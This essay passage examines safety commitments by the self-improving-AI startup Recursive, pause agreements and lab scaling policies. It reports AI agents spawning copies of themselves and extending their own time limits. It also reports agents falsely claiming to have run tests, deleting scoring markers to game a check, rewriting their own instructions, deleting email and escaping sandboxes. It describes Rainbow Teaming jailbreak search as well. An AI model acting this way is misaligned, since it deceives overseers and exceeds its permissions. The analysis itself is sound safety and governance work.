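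Flint's release also shows why a trigger may need to apply before a model is released. Recursive published Flint's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, under a licence that lets anyone use them, and nobody can recall them. This probably matters little for a small coding model. But for a dangerous one, a promise to act on problems discovered after release would be nearly useless.

### What they did in the laboratory

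Researchers can behave better than their written promises require. The precautions in Clune's published experiments have become more detailed, and the earlier experiments show why more detail was needed.

*The AI Scientist* (Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Clune co-wrote, describes a program that does machine-learning research and writes papers about it. In one run the program edited its own code to start another copy of itself, and the copies multiplied until a person stepped in. When its experiments took too long, it tried to extend the time limit instead of making them faster. Another run filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The researchers admitted that they had done little to isolate the program, and recommended running such systems in sealed containers with restricted internet access and limited storage.

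The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent from 2025, had more safeguards. Besides isolating the agents, the researchers limited the time of each run and let the agents change only their own Python code.

The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had never run, so in a side experiment the researchers asked the system to fix this. They scored it with a program that looked for certain markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The researchers could see what it had done because the archive keeps the code of each version.

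Hyperagents, the later system that can also rewrite its own modification procedure, again ran in sealed environments with human oversight, according to its developers.

These precautions are sensible and do limit the experiments, but the researchers chose them and could relax them for the next experiment without asking anyone. An environment that contains a modest coding agent also may not contain a stronger one, as OpenAI found in September when its agents escaped from its restricted environments. GV reports that four Recursive employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune, so the company has people who know the precautions, but it hasn't promised to keep using them.

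### Safety tools built from open-ended search

As further evidence of care, Clune cites useful safety tools that open-ended methods have produced. The best known is Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024), an automated search for prompts that get a chatbot to say harmful things.

The search fills in a grid of ten kinds of harm, such as help with planning a crime, by ten styles of attack, such as asking the chatbot to play a role. Each of the 100 squares holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. At each step, a language model rewrites an existing prompt to suit another square, the chatbot under test answers it, and another model judges whether the answer is more harmful than the one produced by the prompt already in that square. If it is, the new prompt replaces the old one. As in POET, the program that invents obstacle courses, progress on one square can help with another.

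The prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time against every chatbot that Samvelyan and colleagues tested. They then retrained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to refuse such prompts, which cut the success rate from 92% to 0.3% with little loss of general ability. When they repeated the whole search on the retrained model, the new prompts worked 39% of the time. One round of retraining therefore protected the model very well against the kind of attack it had already seen and only partly against a fresh search, though even that was a substantial improvement.

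Automated Capability Discovery, by Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Clune (2025), looks for surprises more broadly. One language model repeatedly invents tasks for a second model, using the results so far to choose interesting new ones. The method produced thousands of tasks for models in the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and grouped them into areas where each model did surprisingly well or badly. Human judges mostly agreed with its automatic scoring. This is useful because people who write tests by hand tend to test for what they already expect. But the method could miss a dangerous ability if it never invents a task that reveals it.

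Neither tool constrains the people who use it. A carmaker learns from crash tests how its car fails, but a separate rule stops it from selling a car that fails. If a fresh search still breaks a retrained chatbot 39% of the time, the company has to decide whether that rate is low enough to release the chatbot, and a company with a launch date has a strong reason to decide that it is.

A company that didn't care about catastrophe at all would still want these tools, since customers don't want a chatbot that a teenager can talk into explaining how to make a bomb. Using the tools therefore doesn't show that the company would give anything up for safety. Better testing can even bring a launch forward. That is fine if the product is safe, but it means a company can do more safety work and move faster at the same time.

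The tools would be most valuable as part of a commitment. Recursive could promise to run Automated Capability Discovery on each new version of the Eureka Machine and stop if the tool found certain abilities. Someone outside the company could choose those abilities and check the results.

### "Safety must precede"

Among people who study open-ended AI, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for restraint. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. Their main point is that most safety testing assumes the AI won't change after the test.

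They express this with a simple formula. Let h(A) be the harm that something the system produces, A, would do, and let M_t stand for what an observer has learned about the system by time t. The estimated risk is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

which is the harm the observer expects given what they know so far. The observer accepts A if R_t(A) is no more than some limit ε. A safety certificate fails if the system's next product is within the limit and a later one exceeds it. Since an open-ended system is supposed to keep producing things that are harder to predict, passing today's test says rather little about next year's products.

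They give examples from OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own computers. One agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. When another agent's memory filled up, it lost an instruction to ask before acting and started deleting its owner's email.

The risk also grows with the number of rounds of self-modification. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each round has a 0.1% chance of introducing a harmful change that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such change is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 8%, over the 80 rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, and 63% over 1,000 rounds. A commitment to test such a system only once, at the start, would be almost useless.

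Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an impossible triangle, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, whose collection of add-on skills grew past 5,400 within 60 days while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. One example can't show that the third must get worse, and a better-sealed environment could let researchers run more experiments safely. But the tension is real, and Recursive advertises both speed and endless invention.

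They want governments to mandate audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems, and they want companies that deploy these systems to test their safeguards and assess catastrophic risks with outsiders. But in answer to critics, they write that their position is "not that OE [open-ended] development should be broadly constrained", while in their introduction they want the risks addressed "before further development". The easiest way to reconcile the two statements is to read them as asking for research to continue alongside safety work, with a stricter standard for releasing the results.

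The distinction between development and deployment works well for most products but less well for self-improving AI. A drug can't poison the public while it is locked in a laboratory. In Clune's 2019 scenario, though, the new intelligence appears while the experiment is running, before anybody has decided to release anything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A rule that applied only at deployment would miss both. Sheth and colleagues don't define "sufficiently capable", so even they leave the trigger unclear.

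### Is it too early for promises?

An advocate can reply that nobody knows enough to set a threshold, so any number chosen now would be a guess. The Darwin Gödel Machine rearranged tools around a language model that it couldn't change, and Flint runs on a laptop. A threshold set too low would stop harmless research and teach people to ignore thresholds, while one set too high would reassure everybody until it was too late to act. On this view, the responsible course is to study the systems first and support good regulation once the facts are known. Clune has a record of supporting regulation.

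This is a reasonable objection to a precise limit on, say, a benchmark score, but a useful trigger doesn't have to be a score. For example, if a system tampers with the tests that judge it, as the agent that removed the markers did, the run could stop until someone outside the team has reviewed it. Another trigger could be any attempt to reach a network the system has no permission to use. Teams could set either trigger without knowing how powerful the systems will become.

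People who disagree about much else also roughly agree on the need for human oversight. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) expresses concern that fear of self-improvement will lead to bad policy. Its writer, who works at OpenAI but gives his own views, still thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws against it. Socher and Amodei also want people to stay involved.

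It is hard to tell when a company has crossed the line. The Eureka Machine already decides what to try next, while people set its goals and can stop it. A commitment could limit how many rounds it runs before a person reads and approves the changes. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but it could still be useful, as speed limits are.

Clune himself thought a large jump in ability might come without warning, which is also a reason to write the rule before the jump. The later a company writes its rule, the more money it has at stake.

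His support for regulation is real. He was one of the 25 authors of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which appeared in *Science* in May 2024. With Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, he warned that unchecked AI could lead to large-scale loss of life and possibly human extinction. They asked for a good deal:

- Major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
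- Companies building the most capable systems should have to show in advance that the risks are acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medicines do.
- Governments should require the registration of those systems, protect whistleblowers, and give outside auditors on-site access from the start of development.
- For exceptionally capable future systems, governments should be ready to license development, and to halt it in response to worrying abilities.

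They also wanted rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. This mostly addresses the worry about fixing thresholds too soon, because people can agree on the rules years before they apply to anyone.

Until such laws existed, they wrote, major AI companies should promptly publish detailed if-then commitments, which set out the safety measures a company will take if its systems turn out to have certain dangerous abilities. Independent experts should scrutinise these commitments. The proposal nearly meets the four-part test, but it includes no consequence for breach.

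So Clune's signature helps his reputation and also sets a standard for his company. Recursive may not have counted as a major AI company in its first year, and it would be unfair to expect a few dozen people to produce as much paperwork as OpenAI. But it says it is on the fastest path to superintelligence, and the *Science* paper was about such systems. Two years after Clune helped ask other companies for if-then commitments, his own public promise is to do more "as needed".

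### What happened to the companies that did promise

The advocates could also point out that precise promises haven't worked very well elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's charter of April 2018 promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building general AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

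This clause requires an action and has something close to a trigger, but OpenAI alone judges whether the trigger has been met, and it faces no penalty for ignoring the clause. Anthropic's Jack Clark puts the chance of an AI that can create its own successor at about 60% by the end of 2028. That is close to the charter's example of a trigger, if such a system counts as general AI and Anthropic counts as having compatible values. OpenAI can deny either, and it has kept competing.

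Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was more thorough. It listed dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. But Anthropic's board could change the policy. In February 2026 the company rewrote it and dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

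Anthropic's change can be defended, because if a careful company pauses alone and a careless one takes the lead, the pause may have made things worse. Clune's decision to build rests on the same reasoning. But the promise now depends on Anthropic having a significant lead, and that condition removes most of it. The leading laboratories are so close together that a significant lead will be rare, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant. The safeguards no longer hold in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

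The policy still has effects that a vaguer one wouldn't. It defines "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and thezvi's *AI #193* quotes a warning in Anthropic's amended share filing that the company "may imminently meet" that definition. Anthropic soon reported that it had. Investors and critics could discuss this because the company had already written down the definition. Recursive hasn't published one, so it couldn't tell investors anything comparable.

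In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Most earlier promises lacked this kind of outside check. The commitments don't specify what a company must do if the evaluators find something alarming.

METR started its work at Anthropic a month before that pledge, so its heavily redacted report isn't really a test of the pledge. But the report is the best guide so far to how much embedded evaluators can learn and how little of that the public may see.

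Outside testers also can't always check the final version of a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a way around its safeguards against cyberattacks after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before release. OpenAI also had no obligation to heed the institute.

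An embedded evaluator would be a relatively large burden for Recursive. A team the size of METR's at Anthropic would have made up nearly a tenth of Recursive's staff in May. But two people could probably follow most of what a company that size was doing, which is impossible at Anthropic.

Some builders no longer think voluntary promises are enough. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects voluntary frameworks may have to develop into widely mandated standards involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. He also wants companies to be able to coordinate a slowdown when necessary.

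### "We stop if the others do"

A company that fears stopping alone can promise to stop if its rivals do. Such a promise is especially relevant to Clune, because his reason for building is that other people will.

In the earlier game between two companies, a doubtful company builds because it fears holding back alone and getting nothing. Suppose it instead promises to hold back only if it can verify that its rival is holding back too. It then gets 4 points if the rival agrees and 1 if the rival doesn't. Building regardless would get it 3 or 1, so the conditional promise is never worse, and it is better when the rival agrees.

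If the prize for building alone rises to 5, each company is better off cheating, at least until the other finds out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the companies collect these points every month for two years. Cooperation earns 4 × 24 = 96. A company that cheats and is caught after *m* months earns 5*m* + (24 − *m*), which is more than 96 only if *m* is over 18. Quick detection therefore makes the promise hold even without a penalty. But if a lead of a few months were enough to win for good, losing points in later months wouldn't deter cheating, and only an enforceable rule would.

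So far companies have asked for the option to slow AI development more than they have committed themselves to slowing it. In June Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes an obvious reason for cynicism, that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but judges Anthropic's leaders to be sincere. Individual researchers can sign public appeals about the pace of development, such as the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", but a founder's signature doesn't commit the founder's company.

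As a newcomer, Recursive has less to gain from a joint pause than Anthropic does, because a pause would keep it well behind the leaders. Whether a pause would bind Recursive also depends on its definition. If the companies agreed to stop only the largest training runs, which are the easiest to verify, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop, but Recursive could keep using the Eureka Machine to improve small models. To bind Recursive, the agreement would have to cover automated research itself, which is much harder to see from outside.

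Recursive could still promise to stop its automated research loops if the larger laboratories stop theirs, and name somebody to check. It would give up nothing while the others keep going, and they would have slightly more reason to think a pause could work. The promise would also fit Clune's argument well, since someone who builds only because others are building should be willing to stop when they do. But Clune also supports building because he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, which would be a reason to continue even if everyone else had stopped.
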